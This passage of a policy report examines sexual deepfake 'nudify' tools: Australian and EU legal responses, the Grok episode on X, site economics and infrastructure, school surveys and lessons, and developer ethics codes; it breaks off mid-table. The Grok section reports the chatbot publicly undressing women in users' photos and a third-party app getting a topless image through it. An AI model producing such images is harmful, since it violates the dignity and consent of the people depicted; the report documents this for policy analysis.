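A newer law, the Digital Duty of Care legislation, deals with this gap. Parliament passed it in November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites that are predominantly used to generate fake nudes or designed mainly for that purpose (Telecompaper, *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*). The September draft gave app stores and search engines 24 hours to remove such an app, links to it and advertising for it (Australian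 Government, 2026, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*). These powers do not depend on the user's age. But the word "predominantly" excludes a general image editor that most customers use for other purposes, even if it can also undress people.

### Did Australian users go elsewhere?

eSafety has published visits from before it acted but not from afterwards. Even the earlier figures are rough. In September 2025 it reported about 100,000 monthly visitors to two of the British company's sites, and in November eSafety gave about 100,000 visits to three. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, expected the withdrawal to have a tangible impact on the number of children victimised, but no published count shows whether it did.

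There is one sign that users may have moved. Australian traffic to the Argentine service rose sharply in the six months to March 2026, reaching nearly 40,000 visits a month. The British company withdrew during that period, so some of its customers could have switched. Even if they made all 40,000 visits, that would equal only about 40% of the closed services' earlier traffic. The other users might have gone to different tools or given up.

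However, the Argentine service could have grown without any displacement. The period includes January 2026, when the scandal over X's chatbot Grok put such tools in the news around the world. Traffic to a single service also rises and falls for reasons specific to that service. Indicator (2025) found that one well-known tool had 1.98 million visits worldwide in October 2025, before the British company left Australia. That was more than twice the tool's monthly average for the six months to May.

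A better test would compare visits to all nudify services from Australia and from a similar country that took no action, such as New Zealand, before and after each withdrawal. Outsiders would struggle to run this test on the services concerned because eSafety does not name them, to avoid advertising them. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the regulator almost the only source on its own success. eSafety could at least publish an updated count of reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images. In September 2025 it said that these reports had more than doubled in 18 months, compared with the total for the previous seven years.

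British experience suggests that dealing with companies individually mattered. Since July 2025 Britain has required sites with pornographic content to check ages properly. In *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 websites that turn uploaded photographs into sexual images. On 1 April 2026, 163 of them were accessible from Britain, and only two verified that users were adults. Another 61 asked users to click "yes", and 100 did not ask at all. The general legal duty had apparently changed very little on these sites, whereas in Australia companies usually responded to an individual warning or direction.

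### The ban in the European Union

The EU ban comes from the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment that adds two prohibited practices to the AI Act. One concerns child sexual abuse material. The other concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

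A provider can break the ban in two ways:

- **Intended tools.** The provider supplies a system whose purpose is to make such material. An undressing website belongs here, and adding a filter would defeat its purpose, so it has to leave the EU market or become a different product.
- **Unsafe general tools.** The provider supplies a system for other purposes, but its design, training or functions make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate technical safety measures.

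The second part is broader than the new Australian powers because it applies to an ordinary image generator even if only a few of its users make sexual deepfakes. Providers do not have to make misuse impossible. *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Bristows, lists the examples of safety measures in the amendment's introductory text: cleaning the training data, safe prompt design, controls on output, filters that classify content, restrictions on use, and systems to detect abuse. None has a required success rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide how many failures a "reasonable" filter may allow. Even a good filter could leave many victims on a large platform. A filter that stopped 99% of 400,000 requests would still let 4,000 through.

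A system's users, or deployers, break the ban only if they use it specifically to make such material. Purely personal use is exempt from both the ban and the labelling duties, so a pupil who makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph at home doesn't break the AI Act, though the pupil may break a national criminal law. The ban also doesn't cover altered pictures that expose no more of the body than the original and don't change the nature of any sexual activity shown.

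The European Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for enforcement when the same corporate group built both an AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, and when an AI system is embedded in a very large platform or search engine. It can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. National authorities deal with most other systems, which probably include most nudify websites.

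The AI Act's maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, and Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus extends this concession to somewhat larger companies. A nudify business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €140,000, which its owner might well risk rather than give up all European customers. The lower limit makes sense for a start-up that gets its paperwork wrong, but it seems poorly suited to a business whose only product is illegal.

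As of early December 2026 the ban has applied for only a few days, so no data on its results can exist yet.

### What happened with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users replied to women's photographs by telling Grok to remove the women's clothes or put them in transparent bikinis. Grok replied publicly, so the women and their followers could see the results.

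The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most dated from the end of December to 11 January. Some requests were degrading without being sexual, such as "make her fat", and the count excludes private requests. In January, the Guardian reported research that put the number of sexualised images in the millions. Because that figure counts images rather than requests, the two can't be used to calculate how often Grok complied.

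On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users, and on 14 January it added safeguards against edits that undress people. After that, Grok appears to have stopped producing what these posts asked for. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. In late March the researchers could still find sexualised images from December on X.

The safeguards also did not cover every product that used the model. *Dangerous by Design*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found that Grok's own phone apps refused to undress women in uploaded photographs. But another company's app, which used Grok to generate images, produced a topless picture of a woman when asked. The testers used AI-generated photographs of fictional women. The app's developer said it had not known that Grok could do this, and tightened the settings. Under the EU ban, a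 regulator facing a similar case would have to decide whether the app's developer, xAI or both had failed to take reasonable measures.

Pressure from regulators only partly explains the restrictions. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, after the first restriction and two days before the second. The EU's investigation, which Reuters reported on 26 January, came after both. Companies often act because they expect an investigation, so regulators may have had more influence than these dates suggest. But xAI was also facing a public scandal, and no known study separates the effects of the two pressures. The episode's influence on the law was probably greater than the reverse. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on sexual deepfake tools, but EU governments and the European Parliament added one to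 their negotiating positions in March 2026.

The new ban might not cover everything that happened on X, because an edit that puts a clothed woman in an ordinary bikini may humiliate her without showing intimate parts or explicit activity. The Tech Transparency Project retested two apps that had produced nudes in January and found that both had stopped doing so but would still show the woman in a bikini. Another app's developer defended such pictures by saying that swimwear is not sexual content. Providers may settle on bikini pictures as the most they can legally offer.

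### The businesses behind the tools

Most nudify services offer one to five free images, then sell credits at roughly $0.10 to $0.50 an image or subscriptions at about $10 to $20 a month, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Many pay people to refer customers. One website claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commission, at up to 40% of the revenue. If the claim is true, the referred customers spent at least $6.5 million.

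The 181 websites in the survey had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had over 9 million. This concentration favours eSafety's method of starting with the most popular services. But there are fewer independent operators than websites. Among 28 sites that the researchers examined closely, they found at least 12 groups with signs of a common operator. Someone who runs several sites can lose one domain and send customers to another. Owners are also hard to identify, since 80% of the 181 domains hid their owner's identity. The companies behind the sites are hard to sue too. One of the busiest sites has registrations in England and Belize, and terms of service under Estonian law.

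Because of this, some campaigners and regulators would rather put pressure on the firms that supply the operators. Indicator found that ten leading nudify sites received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, and attributed the steady traffic partly to technology companies that kept serving them. Meta had shown at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools since 10 September. Six of the ten sites let users log in with a Google account. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's larger sample, 104 of the 181 sites used Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites. The institute says there is no evidence that infrastructure firms knew what these customers were doing. It also warns that operators can switch suppliers quickly, so one firm's refusal would achieve little unless others followed.

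(The Institute's ten busiest sites had 161 million visits in three months, far more than Indicator's ten. Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of sites, since the Institute also counted face-swap and general editing tools that can produce sexual images.)

The sources of those 161 million visits give an idea of what each kind of supplier could achieve:

| How visitors reached the ten busiest sites | Share of visits |
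|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 2.7% |

If search engines stopped listing these sites and nobody found another way in, visits would fall by about a quarter. Removing every social media link and display advertisement would cut them by another 6%. The long-term effect could be larger, because many people who now type in the address must first have seen it somewhere. But over half of visits would not be affected immediately, so Australia's power to block a website could matter more than its power to have search engines remove it.

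App stores have been quicker to remove nudify apps than to keep them out. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported more than 100 nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores, and each company removed over two dozen. The group then searched both stores for terms such as "undress". Of the 95 apps it tested, 38 could show a woman nude or barely dressed, and some appeared as paid advertisements. Apple removed another 15 and Google seven. The apps it identified had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue, but many were general photo editors or face-swap apps, so these totals are a poor measure of how many people used them to make nudes. In June the Institute for Strategic Dialogue repeated searches that had turned up nudify apps in March and no longer found them. The stores can evidently remove such apps from search results, at least for terms that outsiders have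 publicised.

Payment firms have less control over nudify sites than the card logos on many of them suggest. When the Institute followed the payments on 28 sites, it found that card payments often passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Some services also accept a messaging app's own currency, which customers buy through Apple or Google. A rule that binds only banks and card companies would therefore miss part of the trade, and extending it to app stores would reach more of it.

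### Models that people run at home

Every measure so far depends on a company that a regulator can find. Some image generators are free to download and can run on a home computer, where no provider checks requests or keeps records. Many nudify websites use the same models. People also share small add-ons that adapt a model to produce images of a particular person. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites research that found nearly 35,000 of these add-ons available for public download since late 2022.

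The law can still apply to the websites that distribute the files. After warnings from eSafety, Hugging Face, a large host of AI models, changed its terms in November 2025 to require everyone who uploads a model to take steps to minimise the risk that others use it to make child sexual abuse material. Hugging Face must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, or eSafety may act against it. The change could make harmful models harder to find, but it does not remove copies that people already have, and a similar file may be available from a host in another country.

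The EU ban has the same limit. It could require a company to build better safeguards into its next model, but older models will go on working on home computers as long as people keep them.

### Does extra effort deter casual users?

Regulators know that determined people will find another tool. Inman Grant says age checks are no "silver bullet" and argues that regulators should keep "adding friction", making misuse slower, more expensive or more awkward so that some people don't bother. eSafety gave no data to support this, but the argument is plausible, and there is some evidence for it from elsewhere.

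The history of sexual deepfakes suggests that making them harder to create would deter at least a few offenders. Before 2023, making one took skill or a lot of footage, and the best-known victims were prominent women. Indicator dates the spread of cases among schoolchildren to that year, when new tools let anyone with one photograph and an internet connection make a fake nude.

Grok offers more recent support, as requests on X halved between February and March after the chatbot stopped complying, apparently because many people gave up asking. But press coverage was also fading, and nobody knows how many of these users went to a nudify website instead. The study of sexual deepfake websites around the passage of the Take It Down Act is a reason for caution, since posting on the three sites it followed did not fall after a large competitor closed.

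Making nudify tools harder to reach also works less well if one person can make images for many others. On the message board 4chan, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found users who posted photographs of women they knew and asked others to digitally undress them. Those who did so, often with downloadable software, were admired and called "wizards", and some advertised the service for payment. A person who would never install a model can get an image this way by asking. The Australian pupils in eSafety's cases used well-known websites that were free to try. Blocking those sites is more likely to stop a pupil acting on impulse than an adult who already knows where to ask.

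## Teaching pupils about AI and sexual deepfakes

Besides blocking nudify tools, adults can try to persuade pupils not to make sexual deepfakes. Schools are a natural place to do this because the offender is often a classmate of the victim.

### How many pupils are involved

Three American surveys give the most useful figures. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, asked young people whether they had been victims or offenders. In *Hand in Hand* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for civil rights in technology, asked high school pupils what they had heard about at school. In *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of media, asked about AI sexual content more broadly.

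| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | Whether, to their knowledge, anyone had ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of them | 6% |
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | The same people | Whether they had ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else | 2% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology, summer 2025 | 1,030 pupils in grades 9–12 | Whether they had heard of a sexual deepfake being shared that showed someone connected with their school | 12% |
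| Common Sense Media, autumn 2025 | 1,314 people aged 13–17 | Whether they had ever created AI-generated nudes or sexual content | 8% |

The 12% does not measure how many pupils are victims, because hundreds may hear about one picture. It was 15% a year earlier, but the 3-point fall could be partly chance. The 8% includes pictures of fictional characters and of the teenagers themselves, so it is not comparable with Thorn's 2%.

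Thorn's 6% is probably the best estimate of how many young Americans know they have been victims. Common Sense Media's data give a similar figure. Of the teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 11% had seen some that showed themselves, which is about 5% of everyone in the survey. Both figures miss victims who never found out. Thorn's 2% is probably also too low, because people are reluctant to admit to such things and participants under 18 needed a parent's permission.

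Thorn found, surprisingly, that among 13- and 14-year-olds, 10% of boys said they had been victims, compared with 4% of girls. The result needs confirming because those percentages represent only about 15 boys and 5 girls, but lessons that present every victim as a girl may overlook boys who are victims.

UNICEF's surveys in 11 countries show that the problem extends beyond the United States, but its announcement does not include how many of the images came from other children. In American schools, pupils seem to be the main offenders. Pupils and teachers who had heard of such a case most often named pupils, both as the people who shared the deepfake and as the people depicted in it (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024).

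### How young offenders found the tools

Only 24 people in Thorn's survey said they had made a sexual deepfake of someone else, so these percentages are rough. When asked how they had learned about the tools, 71% named social media, 53% a search engine and 25% a direct link from another person, with multiple answers allowed. Most (70%) had downloaded the app from their device's app store.

Some named ordinary editing programs such as Photoshop, so they may not all have used AI. About a third had made a picture of someone under 18. 65% had shared what they made, most often with people at their school or online friends, and 27% said they had never shown it to anyone.

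Their motives varied. A boy of 14 wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him, a boy of 15 was curious, and a woman of 18 had been dared to do it. A lesson about harm might have made the curious boy reconsider, but it would probably have been less likely to deter the boy who wanted revenge, because he intended to hurt someone.

### What schools teach

General AI literacy programmes are mostly about using AI well. In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD published a draft AI literacy framework for schools and planned a final version for 2026. The draft lists 22 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. A teacher could discuss sexual deepfakes under creating with AI, but none of the four headings is about the abuse of other people.

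Estonia's national AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper secondary pupils, and vocational schools were due to join a year later. It provides AI tools for study and trains teachers to use them. Its main aim, that pupils learn with AI rather than let it do their thinking, has little to do with deepfakes.

In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 promotes AI education, but schools seem to treat misuse mainly as cheating. In the survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 48% of pupils had received some information about AI from their school. The most common topic was when they may use AI for assignments (22%), followed by the punishment for breaking the rules and the general risks of AI, such as biased or inaccurate answers (17% each). The research firm SSRS (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Three quarters said their school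 had discussed what they may use AI for, while just over half had learned how to use it safely.

Specific teaching about sexual deepfakes is thinner still. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that 40% of pupils had received at least some discussion or guidance, but far fewer remembered any particular point:

| What the school had told pupils about sexual deepfakes | Share of pupils |
|---|---|
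| How the school would punish someone who shared one | 15% |
| That the law can punish it severely | 12% |
| How it harms the person shown | 12% |
| What a sexual deepfake is | 11% |
| Whom to tell at school | 11% |

Teachers often lack guidance themselves. Only 21% said their school or district had given them a policy on sexual deepfakes.

England has gone further by covering deepfakes in its revised statutory guidance on relationships and sex education, which took effect in September 2026. Under the guidance, secondary schools should teach that sexual images of anyone under 18 are illegal even if AI made them, and that pupils who ask for help will not get into trouble for it. This puts consent, the law and reporting into one course, but it is too new to have results.

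### What teachers propose

Wei, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this*, interviewed 17 middle and high school teachers in ten US states in the summer of 2024. None knew of a sexual deepfake case at their own school, though most thought one could happen there. The teachers' proposals are therefore informed guesses, based on their knowledge of teenagers rather than on experience with such cases.

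Many of the teachers wanted sex education to cover consent, including consent to having one's picture made. One teacher thought some pupils might not see a deepfake as a violation of consent, because it doesn't show the person's real body. This teacher also wanted the classes to be compulsory, since many pupils had skipped them. Four teachers suggested asking pupils to imagine the victim's feelings, for example by discussing a news story. Others would explain the punishments or simply tell pupils that making sexual deepfakes is wrong.

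Some of the teachers' advice was aimed at possible victims, such as to be careful about what they post. Such advice could make victims seem careless, and it offers limited protection because an ordinary clothed photograph is enough to make a fake. Teachers also proposed anonymous reporting, clearer school policies and counselling for offenders as well as victims.

They disagreed about punishment. Sixteen of the 17 expected their school to suspend or expel the offender or send them to a separate disciplinary school. Some thought this would deter others, and some valued it mainly because it would keep the offender away from the victim. Sceptics said that pupils treat a suspension as a holiday and that expulsion moves the problem elsewhere. Three worked in schools that use restorative justice, in which offenders meet the people they hurt and try to repair the harm. Two of those three doubted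 that it would suit sexual deepfakes, because nobody can undo the harm and the meeting could distress the victim again.

Even teachers who favoured lessons might not give them. Some worried about their jobs, or about state restrictions on sex education, and one did not want to "stir the pot".

### What trials of similar lessons found

No known trial has measured whether any of this teaching reduces the making or sharing of sexual deepfakes. Such a trial would have to be large. If 2% of untaught pupils made a sexual deepfake and a lesson halved that to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if they assigned whole schools, rather than individual pupils, to each group, because pupils in the same school tend to resemble each other.

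The nearest evidence comes from programmes against sexual harassment and dating violence. Taylor, Stein and colleagues (2013) tested one called Shifting Boundaries in 30 public middle schools in New York City, with more than 2,500 pupils in 117 sixth- and seventh-grade classes. They assigned the schools by chance to one of four groups:

- **Lessons only.** Six classroom sessions on healthy relationships, gender roles, and the laws and penalties for harassment and dating violence.
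- **School-wide measures only.** Posters that encouraged reporting, school orders telling one pupil to stay away from another, and more staff in places that pupils had marked on a map as unsafe.
- **Both.**
- **Neither.**

The lessons alone did not reduce sexual violence. Six months later, pupils in schools with the school-wide measures reported less of it, whether or not they also had the lessons. The reductions ranged from about a quarter to a half, depending on the measure. In schools that used only the school-wide measures, pupils also reported committing less sexual violence against their peers.

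All these results rely on pupils' own reports, and a programme about harassment can change what pupils call harassment. In one comparison, more pupils said they had experienced harassment, even though they reported fewer incidents. The researchers thought the programme had probably made pupils more aware of it.

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, in 123 classes in the Cleveland area, also found that lessons alone did not reduce sexual harassment, whether classes learned about the law or about setting personal boundaries. Pupils' knowledge and attitudes did improve. Those who took the lessons also reported committing more dating violence, though they may just have become more willing to admit it.

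Shifting Boundaries is unusual because it compared teaching with rules and supervision as ways to reduce the same harm. But school rules are not laws, and the trial was not about AI. Pupils can also make sexual deepfakes at home, where extra staff in the unsafe parts of a school would not help. Stay-away orders and easier reporting could still help after someone shares a picture, and one teacher interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a stay-away order already in use.

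Teaching pupils to intervene as bystanders may do more to reduce the sharing of sexual deepfakes than the making of them. In a trial of the Green Dot programme in 26 high schools in Kentucky, staff trained pupils, especially popular ones, to step in when they saw a risk of violence. By the third and fourth years, pupils in schools with the programme reported committing less sexual violence than pupils in the comparison schools. A sexual deepfake spreads through a school only if classmates pass it on, so a pupil who deletes it and tells an adult can limit the damage. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of training with deepfakes, and it would not help victims if the maker never shows the pictures to anyone.

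### Ignorance, intent and free advertising

The case for lessons depends partly on how many offenders don't understand the harm. In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people thought deepfake nudes hurt the person shown, 7% thought it depended and 9% thought they did not. The most common reason for seeing no harm was that the picture isn't real. Teachers could respond by explaining, for instance, that viewers may think the picture is real and that it can be impossible to remove. Among the people who saw no harm or thought it depended, 40% said they would be more likely to see harm if viewers thought the picture was real.

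Most young people, however, already know that sexual deepfakes are harmful. If offenders are like everyone else, most of them know that they are hurting someone. Offenders may well be more likely than others to think deepfakes harmless, in which case lessons would have more misconceptions to correct, but Thorn's sample of 24 offenders is too small to show whether they are.

Teachers also worried that a warning would give pupils the idea of making sexual deepfakes. One mentioned the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. Because few pupils make sexual deepfakes, even a small effect of this kind would matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pupils would make one without a lesson, and the lesson dissuades a quarter of them, preventing five cases. If it also leads five of the other 980 (about 0.5%) to make one, it doesn't reduce the total.

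That risk was probably greater a few years ago. In autumn 2024, only 31% of the teenagers in Thorn's survey had heard the term "deepfake nudes". A year later, 44% of those in the Common Sense Media survey had seen, usually by accident, sexual content they believed AI had made. Pupils who have seen such material already know that it exists. A lesson can also avoid naming any tools. Wei and colleagues suggest discussing deepfakes within existing courses on relationships or online safety, so that the technology seems less novel.

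Failing to discuss deepfakes with pupils can also do harm. In an Associated Press article carried by PBS, Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center said schools should update their policies on deepfakes and explain them better, because pupils who think the staff are oblivious may feel free to act. Only 20% of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had discussed AI sexual content with a trusted adult, while 34% said they would like to but did not know how to start.

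### When the offender is a child

Unlike a lesson, criminal law lets police seize a phone, preserve evidence and find out who received the picture. In the United States, federal law treats a sexual deepfake of a real child as child sexual abuse material, and the Take It Down Act makes publishing one a separate offence. A ban may also deter pupils who know about it, but 19% of the young people in Thorn's survey thought it was legal for someone under 18 to make a deepfake nude of another minor. Teaching pupils the law might therefore deter more of them, although the Cleveland lessons on law did not reduce harassment.

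The law also depends on someone reporting the offence. Among young people who had not been victims, 53% thought they would go to the police and 62% thought they would tell a parent or another trusted relative. Of the 82 who had been victims, 21% had gone to the police and 34% had told a parent or relative. Severe penalties might make some pupils less willing to report a friend or classmate, though this survey did not test that.

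Some offenders are too young to prosecute. South Korean police reported that about four in five of those caught for sexual deepfake offences in 2024 were teenagers, and that around 100 were under 14, the minimum age for criminal punishment there. Older children can face laws written with adult abusers in mind. A long prison sentence or a place on a sex offender register could damage a 14-year-old's life for decades, so prosecutors and judges may hesitate to use such laws. Wei and colleagues noted that American policymakers had not settled whether young offenders should face the same legal consequences as adults.

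Schools therefore handle much of the punishment, and their responses vary widely. After boys at a New Jersey high school made fake nudes of more than 30 girls in 2023, the school temporarily suspended one boy. A middle school in Louisiana expelled a victim for starting a fight with the boy she accused. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that 71% of teachers who knew of pupils caught sharing sexual deepfakes in 2023–24 said the school had called in the police, expelled the pupils or suspended them for more than three days. The figure for the next school year was 59%, but only 37 teachers answered, so the drop doesn't show that schools have become more lenient.

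In the 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 80% of pupils thought criminal penalties would be effective at preventing people from sharing sexual deepfakes, and 65% thought the same of school-wide discussions about the harm to victims. Short suspensions were rated lowest, at 45%. These are opinions about what would deter other people, and pupils who have never been tempted to share a deepfake may misjudge those who have.

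Courts can also combine punishment with teaching. In 2024 a Spanish youth court convicted 15 pupils from the town of Almendralejo who had made and spread fake nudes of girls they knew. It gave each a year's probation and ordered them to take classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology. Unlike lessons for a whole school, these classes reached only pupils who had already offended, so they could not have given anyone the idea of making deepfakes. But they came after the girls had been harmed, and no published study appears to have examined whether they changed the pupils' behaviour.

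## Training developers and staff: codes of ethics and the EU literacy duty

AI literacy education can also target the people who build AI systems and the employees who work with those systems. Each lesson could have a large benefit, because a developer who adds one good safeguard to a popular product can protect millions of people.

### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, publishes a code of ethics to guide developers' decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code has any effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

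Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. For each of 11 scenarios, everyone then chose one of two actions or answered "unsure". The scenarios included collecting data about users, being honest with a customer and taking code home.

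The code made no significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, often called Dieselgate, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly only during official tests. These are the numbers who were willing to write software that cheats a test:

| | General statement about ethics | ACM code |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 7 of 34 (21%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
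| Professionals | 21 of 56 (38%) | 21 of 49 (43%) |

In all, 40% of the professionals would have written it, although 100 of the 105 said ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

The experiment doesn't prove that codes are useless. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect a difference in a single scenario only if the difference was roughly 25 percentage points or more. The control group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a written code with a vaguer appeal to the same values. And participants only said what they would do, without a manager or deadline pressuring them to act differently.

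Other research is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites further studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions. Murphy-Hill told the researchers' university, NC State (2018), that keeping a code up to date was still admirable, but the profession needed to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

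### What a course might add

When the researchers asked the students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned Dieselgate, and none of those 19 was willing to write the cheating software. Of the other 44 students, 12 were willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide differently if they see how their own choices resemble a well-known scandal.

However, the researchers did not choose which students knew about Dieselgate. Students who follow such news may have cared more about ethics to begin with, or may have guessed the answer the researchers hoped for. They also knew that Volkswagen got caught and paid heavily, so they may have learned caution more than ethics from the scandal. Caution might prevent misuse just as well, if developers think they are likely to get caught.

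Ethics modules in computing courses can use such cases, and they last longer than the few minutes it takes to read a code. The result for the ACM code is therefore little evidence of whether the modules work. But an end-of-term questionnaire measures only attitudes, and the professionals in the experiment show that a favourable attitude may have little effect on what people do.

A better test would give students a design task without mentioning ethics. For example, researchers could ask them to plan a photo-editing app and count how many think of limiting what users can do with a picture of someone else. Better still, researchers could follow graduates into their jobs and compare the products they help build. No known study has linked an ethics module to less misuse of the software its students later built.

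### Developers who knew about the misuse

Some developers already know how people misuse their software. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 11 members of a project that makes free face-swapping software. The project is open source, so anyone can read, copy and change its code. Its leaders had publicly opposed swapping faces without consent and had banned discussion of pornography in its forums.

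The members generally disapproved of sexual deepfakes, but many felt that they could do little to prevent them. They gave several reasons:

- **The licence.** The project's licence lets people use the software for any purpose. One leader said, "We've got very limited control."
- **Removable safeguards.** Leaders had discussed a filter against pornographic images and a watermark. Many members saw no point, because anyone could delete either from the public code. One leader also feared that users would move to a copy of the project that had no ethical rules.
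- **Other tools.** If the project closed, people would use one of its competitors.
- **Responsibility.** Some members put the blame on the user alone, and compared the software to paint or to Photoshop.

The fear of displacement, that users will move to an unregulated copy, is reasonable. Some of the other reasons are weaker. The leader who regretted having so little control had helped to choose the licence, although changing it later would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. A filter can be useful even if an expert can remove it. One member pointed out that people who want to make abusive pornography mostly want the result and don't care how the software works, so a filter could stop many of them.

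The project did have some control over whom it helped. Members refused technical support to people who wanted to make pornography and banned some of those who asked. But one leader sometimes learned from automatic crash reports that people were using the software for pornography, and chose to overlook it because the reports helped him fix bugs.

A course could have corrected some of the members' mistaken beliefs, such as those about licences. Some also thought it acceptable to make pornography of a person without consent as long as nobody else saw it, which ignores the harm of making such an image even for private use. But the members held back mostly because they were committed to open source and believed they could not control users, and more information about deepfakes would hardly have changed either.

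There are serious arguments for that commitment. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022), the Free Software Foundation argues that a licence should not forbid even using software for torture, because nobody could enforce the ban. Developers also disagree about ethics, so one licence might exclude meat producers and another armies, and a company that combined many pieces of software would struggle to comply with them all. Supporters of "ethical source" licences reply that developers should have a say in how others use their work. Such a licence might deter a legitimate company, but it seems unlikely to deter someone already breaking the law by publishing sexual deepfakes.

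Outside pressure changed the project's behaviour. After news reports connected it with sexual deepfakes, Google removed it from search results, and GitHub, the site that hosts its code, made visitors log in to see it. One leader said that the project published its ethical statements in response. It also adopted a code of conduct, because GitHub would not remove the login requirement without one. Google and GitHub were intermediaries acting on their own policies, and their measures reached developers who already knew about the problem. The measures were uneven, though. Members complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website and apparently faced no such restrictions.

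The interviews cannot show whether the statements and bans led to fewer sexual deepfakes. They also cover only one project, which Widder and colleagues chose because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics. Developers with worse intentions would probably have refused an interview.

### Who takes the course, and who decides

Those same developers would probably avoid an ethics course, or ignore it if a university made them attend. This selection problem is worse for developers than for most other learners. A lesson that protects half of a bank's customers from a scam may reduce losses a good deal. But even if a course persuades 99 out of every 100 developers who could build a nudify tool to refuse, the last one can still serve everyone who wants it, since a single website can handle millions of visitors.

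Training is more likely to work for general products, whose developers may not have thought about misuse. The developer whose app produced a topless picture through Grok said it had not known this could happen. If that is true, someone trained to look for misuse could have found the problem before the app's release. A course that covers only technical faults might not help. Widder and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by flawed software, such as a biased hiring program, and harm caused by software that works as its developers intended. Face-swapping software can be well suited to abuse even when it has no bugs.

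Developers who notice a risk may not have the power to act on it. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that whether to build a tool at all is a question of business ethics that goes beyond the individual developer's work. In a survey of software developers, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 people whose main priority was meeting a release deadline said that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. People who put quality first reported significantly less interference. The groups are small and the answers are self-reported, but the results suggest that an ethics course would do more good where managers allow time to apply it.

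Supporters of training reply that trained staff notice risks earlier, when they are easier to fix, and that managers cannot act on a problem nobody has mentioned. Staff objections have had mixed results. Engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating software, according to McNamara and colleagues, but only to their managers, and the company went ahead. At Google, employees protested against a contract to supply the US military with AI that could help to target drone strikes, and the company decided not to renew it. Widder and colleagues note that Google could do this easily because it had one identifiable customer and a contract that was about to end, neither of which an open-source project has.

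Staff at both companies recognised the problem and spoke up, but the two management teams responded differently. Neither case shows that training led staff to speak up. No known study from 2025 or 2026 compares trained and untrained developers on how early they notice possible misuse, how often they report it or whether their employer then changes the product.

### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has made this kind of education a legal duty for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It replaced the original wording (European Commission, *Article 4*) with a weaker version (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

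| | Original duty | Duty since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
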